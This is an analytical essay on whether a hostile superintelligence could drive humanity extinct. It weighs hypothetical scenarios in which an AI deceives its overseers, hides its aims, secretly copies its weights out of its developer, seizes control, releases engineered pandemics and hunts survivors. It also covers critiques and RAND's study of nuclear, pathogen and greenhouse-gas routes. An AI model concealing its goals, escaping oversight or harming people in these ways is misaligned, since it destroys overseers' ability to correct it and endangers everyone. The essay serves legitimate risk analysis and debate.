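# Could humanity survive a hostile superintelligence? The case for and against extinction by engineered plague or nanotechnology

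## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A hostile superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more capable than people, acts against them and might kill them all. Two possible weapons come up often in the debate over whether humanity could survive one. The first is an engineered pandemic, in which a disease spreads from a deliberately designed or altered organism. Biologists already alter organisms routinely. The second is molecular nanotechnology, a class of machines that nobody has built, which would make objects by placing molecules or atoms precisely and might also build copies of themselves.

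People who argue about this question often use the same words for different events. For example, "p(doom)" is the usual shorthand for a personal guess at the chance of disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who quote a p(doom) mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two researchers who both answer "20%" may therefore be estimating the chances of different events, so the terms need careful definition.

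### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including science, planning and persuasion. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, defines it more loosely as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human". Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a stricter definition in *Superintelligent* (2016). He grades a machine's performance in each domain as subhuman, par-human (about as good as most people), weakly superhuman (better than everyone most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a significant margin) or optimal (nobody could do better). By his definition, a superintelligence must reach one of the top two levels in every cognitive domain.

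The definition includes an "optimal" level because some tasks have a ceiling. At noughts and crosses, for example, even a superintelligence could only draw against a competent opponent. Weapons may have limits too, and the definition covers how well a system thinks, not what physics and biology permit or what the system can reach. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and still have little influence outside the setting where people use it. A further argument is therefore needed to show that superior thinking would lead to superior power.

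No superintelligence is known to exist. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known book-length case that a superintelligence would kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) say that none exists yet. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, but also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Superintelligence is therefore an assumption of the question. Someone who doubts that anyone will build one can still ask what would happen if somebody did.

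The sense of "superintelligence" above is unrelated to a recent US government usage in which an ordinary chatbot is "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order binds only the executive branch, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* (2026) explains, and the statutory definition of AI stands for now. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term.

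### Hostile and indifferent AI

A hostile AI acts against humanity on purpose, either because it wants people harmed or because it treats them as an obstacle. An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight and may kill people as a side effect of doing something else. Neither kind needs emotions or consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a badly specified objective, or a learned one that generalises unexpectedly, can produce catastrophic behaviour without malice.

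Nate Soares describes the indifferent case in *But why would the AI kill us?* He quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things store energy, so an AI with large projects could burn the biosphere as fuel. It could also enclose the sun to collect its output, which would freeze the Earth. In both scenarios, the AI kills people without targeting them, by using something they need to live.

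Soares then gives a second reason, which makes the boundary between the two kinds less clear. A humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another that might seriously rival the first, and getting rid of people might be easier than policing them forever. An AI that reasoned this way would kill people deliberately without having any feelings about them. It counts as hostile under the definitions here, since "hostile" describes what the AI sets out to do.

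Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists ways people might die that fit the same distinction between hostile and indifferent AI. A hostile AI might kill people because doing so helps it win or keep power, or because it wants them dead. An indifferent AI might expand its industry until the planet no longer supports human life.

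The distinction affects which evidence is relevant and how hard it is to cause extinction. An AI that designs a plague has chosen to kill people, so research on engineered disease is mainly relevant to hostile AI. A hostile AI that uses a weapon also has to deal with anyone who survives it. Boiling the oceans would leave no survivors, but an AI with enough industry to do that would presumably have defeated humanity already.

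### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Human extinction means the death of every living human, but many writers on AI risk use a looser definition. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), for instance, calls an event "omnicidal" if it kills all or almost all humans. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An omnicidal event in the loose sense could thus leave over a hundred times as many people as he thinks a recovery needs. Extinction would follow if, for example, a pandemic killed nearly everyone and the AI's machines then found and killed the people on the islands, ships and bases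 that the disease never reached. That second part is the follow-up stage, meaning the actions needed after a first attack to reach people who escaped it.

Authors define "extinction" slightly differently. Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction if an AI takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. He counts people as dead if the AI has changed them into extremely different people without their informed consent, but not if they agreed to continue as digital copies. His percentages are therefore close to, but not exactly, estimates of strict extinction.

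Collapse of civilisation means a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology, industry and institutions that keep the present world running. Nuclear war is the standard example. Vermeer judges that if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the result would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive. A collapse may or may not be recoverable, and a failure to recover within a century wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki ask that anyone who calls a collapse irreversible explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

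Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose any real say over their future. It needn't involve a disaster. Governments and companies could hand one decision after another to AI systems, because the systems decide faster and better, until no institution remains through which people could take the decisions back. The population might still be large, healthy and rich. Delegation counts as disempowerment only if it is permanent, since people who delegate can usually change their minds.

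"AI takeover" is a narrower term, meaning that AI systems gain effectively all power on Earth without human consent. Greenblatt excludes cases in which the AIs buy or trade for power and largely keep their side of the deal. If a takeover lasts, the people who live through it are disempowered. The gradual route in the last paragraph leads to disempowerment without a takeover, because people agree to each step. Extinction doesn't strictly require a takeover either, since an AI could release something lethal and then stop working when the power stations fail.

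Evidence for one of these outcomes doesn't carry over to the others. A model in which a disease kills several billion people supports a claim about mass death. A claim of collapse also requires showing that the survivors couldn't keep essential systems going, and a claim of extinction requires showing that the last scattered groups would die as well. There is no reason to expect the average death rate to apply to those groups, because they differ from everyone else in ways that affect survival, such as their distance from other people and their dependence on infrastructure. Similarly, a test in which an AI evades its overseers provides some evidence about takeover, but very little about whether the AI would kill anyone afterward.

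Extinction and takeover are different risks, so even a proof that AI could never kill the last few thousand people would leave the risk of takeover unchanged.

Sienicki and Sienicki define a separate probability for each outcome. Q_bio is the probability that humanity avoids extinction, given that AI has started some harmful process F, so the risk of extinction given F is 1 − Q_bio. Q_civ and Q_agency are the corresponding probabilities of avoiding irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human influence. The three can differ widely for the same F. For example, a bloodless seizure of power might leave Q_bio near 1 and Q_agency near 0. Multiplying them can give the wrong probability of avoiding all three outcomes, because they may not be independent. If, for illustration, Q_bio is 0.9 and Q_agency is 0.5, multiplying gives 0.45. But humanity can keep its influence only if it survives,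 so the probability of avoiding both extinction and the loss of influence is 0.5.

### Four questions inside the one

Vermeer and his RAND colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity. It would need extinction as an objective. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough. And it would have to keep going without people to support it, since the follow-up stage comes after society has started to fall apart. The team asked only whether an AI could succeed, and deliberately left out whether it would try. With that put back in, the whole problem divides into four questions:

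- Does a means exist that could kill everyone?
- Could the AI carry it through to the last survivors?
- Could the AI live without people?
- Would it prefer their death to the alternatives?

Whether a superintelligence could have the means to cause human extinction is mostly a question of biology, physics and chemistry. If the laws of nature don't permit such a weapon, intelligence can't produce one. But a superintelligence might find means that no human has thought of, so a list of known weapons can't fully settle the question.

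Completing the attack is a separate problem, because people react. They isolate themselves, develop treatments, shut down computers and fight back with weapons. A method that would kill everyone if no one reacted may fall well short of that once people notice the attack.

AI systems are self-sufficient, or able to live without people, if they can power, repair and replace their own hardware with no human labour. To complete an extinction, an AI only has to keep running until the last survivor dies. To gain anything from the extinction afterwards, it has to run indefinitely, which is much harder because it needs mines, chip factories and everything that supplies them. An AI that cares about anything in the further future, but can't yet run indefinitely, has a strong reason to keep people alive for now. This reason doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care whether it continues.

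The remaining question is whether the AI would prefer to kill everyone. An AI in a strong position might instead bargain with people, rule them, confine them or ignore them, so an argument that it could kill everyone doesn't show that it would prefer to.

The four answers depend on one another, so separate estimates can't just be multiplied here either. Robots that could maintain a power grid could probably also search for survivors, so a "yes" to one question makes a "yes" to another more likely. In other cases, a "yes" to one makes a "yes" to another less likely. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, suggests in a comment on Soares's essay that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to prevail, whereas a very powerful one could protect itself from people with very little effort. If he is right,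 the systems most able to kill people would have less reason to do so.

The list fits a deliberate attack better than it fits indifference. An indifferent AI would kill people through the effects of its own industry, so it would not need to hunt survivors, and it must already be self-sufficient to have built industry on that scale. Human survival would then depend almost entirely on whether the AI would accept a small loss to keep people alive.

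### Who holds what

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They expect it to develop goals that conflict with human ones and to win the conflict easily. Greenblatt guesses that human extinction is around 25% likely if AIs whose aims go badly against their developers' intentions take over. Christiano thinks the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths is closer to 50% than to 99%. Vermeer reports that his team found it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction.

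These people disagree less directly than a comparison of their numbers would suggest. The RAND team set motive aside and studied means and obstacles. Greenblatt and Christiano start from an AI that has already won, and most of their uncertainty is about what it would want and what it would have had to do to win. One could consistently accept the RAND finding for AIs that still face organised human resistance and Greenblatt's 25% for AIs that no longer do. Yudkowsky and Soares make the largest claim, since theirs requires either a "yes" to all four questions or an indifferent AI whose industry makes the planet uninhabitable.

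## The argument from capability and the scenarios written to illustrate it

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, so the case that one could kill everyone starts from a general theoretical argument about what planners much better than humans can do. Several writers have added stories to illustrate how that might happen, and defenders often answer criticism of the stories by returning to the general argument.

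### The lower-bound argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A planner that is much better than its opponents finds means that they haven't thought of.
2. The means that people can already describe are therefore only some of those open to a superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence would use one of those described means only if it had found nothing better. So if any of them would kill everyone, its real prospects are at least that good.
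4. People who can't name the method it would use therefore have no reason to feel safe.

Yudkowsky gives the best-known version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) to kill everyone. In his scenario, everybody on Earth drops dead in the same second. He calls it a "lower-bound model", meaning that a real attack would be at least as deadly.

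Chess gives some support to the idea that better planners find unforeseen means. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can predict the result but not the moves. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors about the arrival of superintelligence, uses the same comparison to warn readers about its own guesses. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 against a modern army, whose weapons the cavalry couldn't have listed in advance. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, quotes this comparison.

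In both cases, though, the winner has advantages that a new superintelligence may lack. A chess player needs only better thinking to make better moves, and the modern army arrives with its weapons already built. A modern officer sent back to 1825 with only his knowledge would need years, and other people's foundries, before he could threaten a regiment. A new superintelligence would start closer to the officer's position, although it would know far more and the world around it would have far better factories.

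A described method sets a lower bound only if it would work. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he says he uses nanotechnology as his example because detailed analysis shows what is physically attainable. If he is wrong about the physics, his example sets no bound, and the conclusion depends on the general claim that better planners find better means. That claim doesn't imply that they find means good enough for every goal, so a superintelligence's best plan might still leave survivors.

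### Why the attack is usually secret and sudden

In most of the scenarios, the AI hides its aims while it prepares and then strikes everywhere almost at once. Secrecy protects the AI while people can still switch it off. In *AI 2027*, the AI could plausibly attempt an open coup at the end of 2027, but it holds back because the humans could probably still "pull the plug". Instead, it gains influence through ordinary politics until nobody can stop it.

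If people start dying in one city, everyone else gets a warning and time to react. In the scenarios, the weapon therefore spreads before it does any harm and then strikes everywhere at once, so that the warning comes too late to help anyone.

The AI can't rehearse this kind of attack in full. *AGI Ruin* stresses that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to kill them all, because they won't get a second chance. An AI planning a secret worldwide strike is in a similar position. It could test parts of the plan, but a full-scale trial would be the attack itself, and a failed attack would show people what they were facing. Yudkowsky makes this point about destroying every advanced AI chip in the world, which nobody could try and fail to do a thousand times, because people would notice. The more a scenario relies on surprise, the more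 the AI must get right the first time without having observed it at that scale.

An AI would also have less reason to hide as it became more powerful, and little reason once people could no longer hurt it.

### Four illustrations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of the sequence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as one way a takeover might go. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it then becomes the main source of its own improvement. In a covert phase, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it needs to. In an overt phase, it carries out the plan, "perhaps" killing people at the start to remove opposition.

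Bostrom's AI has "superpowers" in areas such as hacking, strategy and technology research. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI with a hacking superpower would by definition outmatch all the world's other hackers. The claim that any AI would get so far ahead of everyone else combined needs evidence.

In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, an AI with internet access makes molecular nanotechnology with the help of people who don't know what they are dealing with. The machines copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at a set time. He claims that this is physically possible, which is disputed, and that a superintelligence could do at least as well, but he doesn't predict that it would choose this method. Even with such a weapon, the AI would have to either wait until the machines had reached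 every polar base and submarine, or strike earlier and leave some people alive.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, an AI called Sable secretly copies its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) out of the company that built it. It then gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic of a disease that looks like a mild cold and later causes cancer. Sable doesn't use the disease to kill everyone, because it still needs people to keep the power on and the data centres running. Frightened people give AI systems more computing power to search for cures, and more of the work that the sick can no longer do. Sable gets rid of people only once it is far more capable and no longer needs them, either by killing them directly or by expanding industry until the planet is uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an example and don't claim to know how events would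 go.

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* is the most complete of the four, with both self-sufficiency and a follow-up stage. The AI is useful and trusted for years while robot factories spread over more land. In mid-2030, it finds the remaining people too much of an impediment and releases several biological weapons that infect almost everyone unnoticed before they become lethal. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

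*AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal, while Yudkowsky claims less for his nanotechnology scenario. *AI 2027* also calls its scenario one of many possible futures, disclaims any particular attachment to it, and includes a second ending in which humans stay in control.

In *AI 2027*, the killing comes after the AIs have effectively won and everyone knows they could overpower humanity. This makes the attack easier to believe, since nobody is left who could organise a defence. But it also makes the motive more important, because an AI in that position could leave people alone without much risk to itself.

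### Experiments, materials and time

Many critics accept that a superintelligence would think better than people but doubt that this would be enough. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom expects the relationship between a superintelligence and people to resemble that between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but mice have not suffered much as a result.

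Kraus has a more specific doubt about how quickly a superintelligence could do research and develop new weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to rely on simulations and to extract everything it can from existing data. They also expect it to over-engineer its technology, so that the technology works despite remaining uncertainty, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could speed up the work enormously, but he still thinks something like a microscopic self-copying factory might be hard to invent, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

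Part of this disagreement is about information. *AGI Ruin* points out that one bit of evidence, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can at best rule out half of the possibilities. Twenty perfect answers could therefore pick out one possibility among about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). People usually need far more evidence than that, so a better reasoner might need much less than they do. But an answer provides a full bit only if it wasn't predictable and bears on the question. If two designs fit all existing data equally well, thinking about those data won't show which one works, and somebody has to run an experiment.

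Yudkowsky's example of fast learning is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go suits this method unusually well because its rules are short and complete, so a computer can simulate any number of games with perfect accuracy. Nobody has an equally accurate simulator of the human body, let alone of eight billion people reacting to an epidemic.

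*AI 2027* itself allows for this kind of limit. At one point, 300,000 copies of an AI each think about 50 times as fast as a human, which multiplies out to the labour of 15 million researchers. But they speed up progress in AI software only about 50-fold, because they have to wait for computing power to run experiments. The robot economy then takes about two more years to grow. The objection from experiments and materials is therefore much stronger against an attack within weeks of the AI's creation than against one after years of industrial growth with human help.

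### What detail does to a story's probability

Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability, because the detail also has to be true. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. Readers often find a vivid, detailed story more likely than a bare claim because it is easier to imagine. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticizes its "daisy chain of thought experiments".

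Kraus finds it unrealistic that, in the Sable story, the company does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for the AI's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague even after years of it. He also points out that people could make every obstacle in the story harder for a real AI to overcome, for example by tightening security at AI companies and biology laboratories.

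The usual reply is that the argument doesn't depend on one exact story. If a step failed, the AI would try something else, so the relevant probability is that at least one route succeeds. The details do seem easy to change. 80,000 Hours says in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* that its own video version of the Sable story differs from the book in several ways.

The reply works only as far as the routes are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that ten routes each have a 30% chance of working, but all of them first require the AI to hide its aims from its overseers, which has a 50% chance. The probability that some route works is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.7^10), or about 49%. That is far above the 15% for a single route, but adding more routes could never raise it above 50%. The four illustrations share requirements of this kind, since in each the AI has to conceal its intentions from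 people long enough to prepare and then get something done in the physical world.

*AI 2027* defends detail on other grounds. It argues that an abstract claim that intelligence would find a way to win would have lost much of the project's value, and that writing concretely gave a better sense of the strategic landscape. That seems to me a good reason to write scenarios, but not a reason to think any particular one is likely.

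### Whether the argument can be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more basic complaint. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but no testable ones about earlier systems. They don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Their main target is the claim that AIs will develop alien aims, but the complaint also applies to the lower-bound argument, because whenever someone shows that one weapon would fail, a defender can say that a superintelligence would find another.

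The assumption of secrecy adds to the difficulty, because a dangerous AI that behaved well until it was ready to strike would look like a safe one until then. Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of a well-behaved AI to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. The comparison is fair for present AI systems but weaker for a superintelligence, because people have long experience of coworkers and none of superintelligences.

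Defenders have two main replies. One came from a reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, who objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts. The other is that testability depends on which theories one compares. The theory that humanity would survive a hostile superintelligence doesn't make distinctive predictions about today's chatbots either. If both theories predict the same observations until a superintelligence exists, neither can be tested until then.

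That reply gives a reason not to dismiss the argument, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the conclusion. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If observation can't yet favour either theory, such a high estimate must rest almost entirely on the theoretical argument, including the steps that critics dispute.

The claim that some workable method exists could be proved by one example, but it is hard to refute because any list of failed methods might leave out one that works. Evidence can still make the claim more or less likely, just as doctors become more or less hopeful about curing a certain cancer as treatments succeed or fail. Parts of the argument can also be tested now, such as how much research an AI can do without experiments.

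Barnett and colleagues expect more evidence to arrive before any superintelligence does. They point out that there is a wide range between powerless agents and agents that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity. AIs in this range might try to take over and fail, and people could learn from those failures. Yudkowsky answers that many of the problems won't appear until a system is already dangerous. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect such a sudden change.

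### When a favoured example fails

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted most of the *AI 2027* story for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. He thought a bioweapon was quite unlikely to wipe out humanity as cleanly as the scenario describes. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, largely conceded the point. He expected reality to be messier, and said that the authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He could imagine a messy war, but one in which the AI had both greater skill and a stronger position.

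Abram Demski, commenting on the same post, fell back on the lower-bound argument that the AI's actual method would probably be better than any plan people could come up with. He added that people in the story would depend on AIs for their defences, so the AIs could build those defences badly or not at all. When Kokotajlo made a similar point, Tom Davidson replied that this might expose the AIs, since human experts could list promising defences themselves and notice what was missing.

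Kokotajlo's concession matters more for extinction than for takeover, because the winner of a messy war might control the planet but still have to find scattered survivors.

A similar dispute broke out over Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, and people argued about it using the example of a ship. A passenger keeps insisting that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. He might be right, but the other passengers should now trust him a little less. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the original warning was about a saboteur on board. Blowing up the boilers was only one way he might sink the ship, so finding them sound is little evidence that he will fail. The critics answer that if ten methods, picked because they looked the most convincing, all turned out not to work, people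 should worry less about the saboteur, so even one failure should reduce their worry somewhat.

Simple probability shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *a* be the chance that the favoured method works, and *b* the chance that some other method works if it doesn't. Before anyone checks the favoured method, the chance that at least one method works is *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*. If the favoured method fails, that chance falls to *b*, a drop of *a*(1 − *b*). If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.9, confidence drops only from 95% to 90%. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, it drops from 60% to 20%. For someone who never had much faith in the favoured method, with *a* at 0.05 and *b* at 0.2, it drops only from 24% to 20%.

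The critics are right that confidence should fall, though it may fall very little, as the defenders say. Most of the disagreement is about *b*, which depends on why the example failed. If nanotechnology failed because of a peculiarity of one material, other methods would be almost unaffected. If it failed because the AI needed years of experiments or couldn't reach everyone on Earth in time, many other methods would probably face the same obstacle. Someone who still puts *b* at 0.9 needs a reason that doesn't depend on the failed example. Appealing to the general power of intelligence won't persuade people like Davis, who doubt that intelligence has such power.

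## Structured scenario studies of whether AI could kill everyone

In a structured scenario study, researchers take one way people might die, work out what an attacker would need at each stage, and look for what could stop it. The main example is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the team (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) began as sceptics. They also thought forecasts, which often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, were of little use for policy, so they tried to work out in detail how an AI could do it.

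### What RAND tried to disprove

The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

One sound scenario would refute this hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", a scenario that might kill everyone doesn't refute it unless someone can show that it would. The hypothesis could therefore go unrefuted without being very reassuring.

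The RAND researchers chose nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard them as threats to human existence. For each, they asked how an AI might exploit it and whether anyone would survive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the RAND report at length, calls this wargaming, but Vermeer describes an analysis by his team of three. RAND's exercises with human players are a separate project.

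### Nuclear war

The team considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people with authority to launch, using political disinformation or falsified technical data. It might also gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems at a future time when safeguards were weak.

RAND's verdict doesn't depend on how hard any of these would be, because the team judged that even launching all 12,000-plus warheads would most likely leave survivors. People are too numerous and scattered to target directly, since each warhead would have to kill more than 650,000 on average. Even if the AI chose the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

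The comparison with the meteor suggests that a smaller shock needn't kill everything, since some animals survived that impact, but it doesn't show how much cold and darkness humans could survive. The argument from the number of warheads is stronger, because better planning can't add to the present stockpile. It would be weaker against an AI that had already taken over the factories and could build more.

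### Pathogens

Vermeer says his team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. They judged that an engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help it spread worldwide quickly. In the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, the researchers are more cautious, saying they couldn't determine whether this scenario presents a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

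The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so even an extremely deadly disease wouldn't reach everyone. The AI would need another way to kill the survivors. By then, many of the people who ran its power stations and data centres would be dead, and the team thought the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down.

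In RAND's analysis, either human helpers or generally capable robots would also have to do the physical work. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies threats to human existence, objects to the emphasis on robots in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that an AI could hire people or persuade them to help. This objection is reasonable for the first attack but weaker for the follow-up stage, because human helpers who hunted down the other survivors would still be alive, and the AI would need a way to kill them.

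### Greenhouse gases

RAND judged that an AI couldn't cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, since people would move to wherever they could still live, even to the poles. But industry can also make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth where humans could live.

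With this method, the attacker doesn't have to find anyone, because changes to the atmosphere would reach even islands that could keep out a disease by closing their harbours. People in sealed, cooled shelters might survive for a while, but they would have to hold out for a very long time.

The researchers called this scenario a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis. They hesitated because they weren't sure how AI would be instrumental in it. A government with enough chemical plants could do the same. The scenario therefore shows that a means of killing everyone probably exists, without showing that AI makes anyone much more likely to use it.

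Secrecy would be a serious problem for the attacker. The AI would have to organise the manufacturing while hiding its purpose, its actions and their effects, despite international monitoring. Vermeer compares the quantities to plastic production, which industry can handle, but production on that scale would be noticed. If the AI needed 300 megatons and took ten years to make them, for example, it would have to produce 30 million tons a year without anyone stopping it.

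RAND examined the three means one at a time but noted that a capable attacker might combine them. If a second attack targeted the survivors of the first, neither would have to kill everyone alone. The separate findings probably understate what an AI could do with more than one of these means, but each extra preparation would give people another chance to discover the plan. The researchers also warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived the attack.

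### The four requirements

From the three scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection, and the ability to operate without human maintainers. Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He points out that developers are already trying to build more autonomous systems and have seen that AI is capable of scheming and deception.

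The list fits the pathogen scenario best. For the greenhouse-gas scenario, The Sociable reports RAND's minimum requirements as large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction. The ability to operate without people isn't among them, presumably because the gases would keep heating the planet after the machines stopped.

The first requirement also has an exception. RAND argued that nobody could heat the planet this much by accident, because they would have to deliberately hide it from human observers. But hiding it is necessary only while the observers could act on what they saw, so the argument doesn't rule out an indifferent AI that takes over and then ruins the planet through its industry. The four requirements are best read as conditions for a successful attack on people who can still resist.

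Within that limit, necessary conditions are useful because they put an upper bound on the risk. Similarly, if several covert plans all require secrecy, the chance that any of them succeeds is no higher than the chance that secrecy holds. RAND gives no percentages for its conditions, so readers who want a number have to estimate them themselves.

Each condition that an attack requires is also a point where people could interrupt it. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would also help against human attackers. He supports research on AI safety but opposes shutting AI development down, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and that the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Someone could accept all of RAND's scenario analysis and still weigh those benefits and risks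 differently.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory published a reply the month after RAND's report. Its first objection was that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three familiar threats. It argued that RAND's researchers were trying to predict the choices of something much cleverer than themselves.

This is the lower-bound argument again. It is a good reason not to treat RAND's study as proof of safety. But RAND's hypothesis was about whether anyone could describe a conclusive scenario, and suggesting that an unspecified better method exists doesn't describe one. One reader of the Observatory's post asked for a concrete example of a strategy that RAND had missed.

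The Observatory's second, stronger objection is that RAND asked how hard it would be to kill everyone directly, whereas conquerors usually take control by killing a few people and frightening the rest. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered, and puts the deaths at 1,150 in a country of 9 million, or about 0.01%. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan", if it wanted to. It might not need much force, since it could use the media to manipulate what people believe.

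Much of the difficulty of causing extinction in RAND's scenarios comes from people who can still isolate themselves, monitor the atmosphere and stop maintaining the machines. An AI in secure control could forbid isolation, take over the monitoring and wait until robots could do the maintenance. It would no longer need secrecy and could repeat a failed attempt. The greenhouse-gas scenario changes most, because the need for concealment was its main obstacle.

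RAND's limited scope doesn't excuse the omission. A reader in the same discussion defended the study on the grounds that it deliberately covered only techniques capable of causing extinction, and Vermeer's team did leave out motive on purpose. But the order in which an AI does things isn't a matter of motive. RAND asked whether an AI could succeed, and taking control before killing people is one way it might. The Observatory is right on this point, and "very hard" is a fair verdict only for an AI that attacks before it has taken control.

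The reply doesn't show that extinction is likely, however. The takeover becomes the hard part, and neither RAND's three scenarios nor the Observatory's essay examines it in any detail. Rotterdam is a poor guide to such a takeover because the Germans already had an army in the country and the Dutch could expect most of their people to live if they surrendered. People who believed that a conqueror would eventually kill them all would have much less reason to give up. The Dutch government also carried on from London, and the occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting, whereas an AI would need lasting control of the whole world.

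The Observatory's phrase "if desired" matters because an AI that had won could also leave people alive. RAND didn't study what such an AI would want, and the Observatory also says it prefers to focus on capabilities. It concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

### Evidence for each link

In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to an existential catastrophe into transitions and ask what evidence supports each one, rather than beginning with a weapon. In their example, an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and people then fail to preserve or recover what they need. They stress that the order can vary and that some steps may coincide.

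Each transition needs its own argument. In their biology example, evidence that people do better on an information task with an AI's help doesn't establish that they could succeed in a laboratory, and success in a laboratory would be weak evidence that public-health measures would fail worldwide. An argument for extinction needs evidence for every step, and most of the available evidence is about the early ones.

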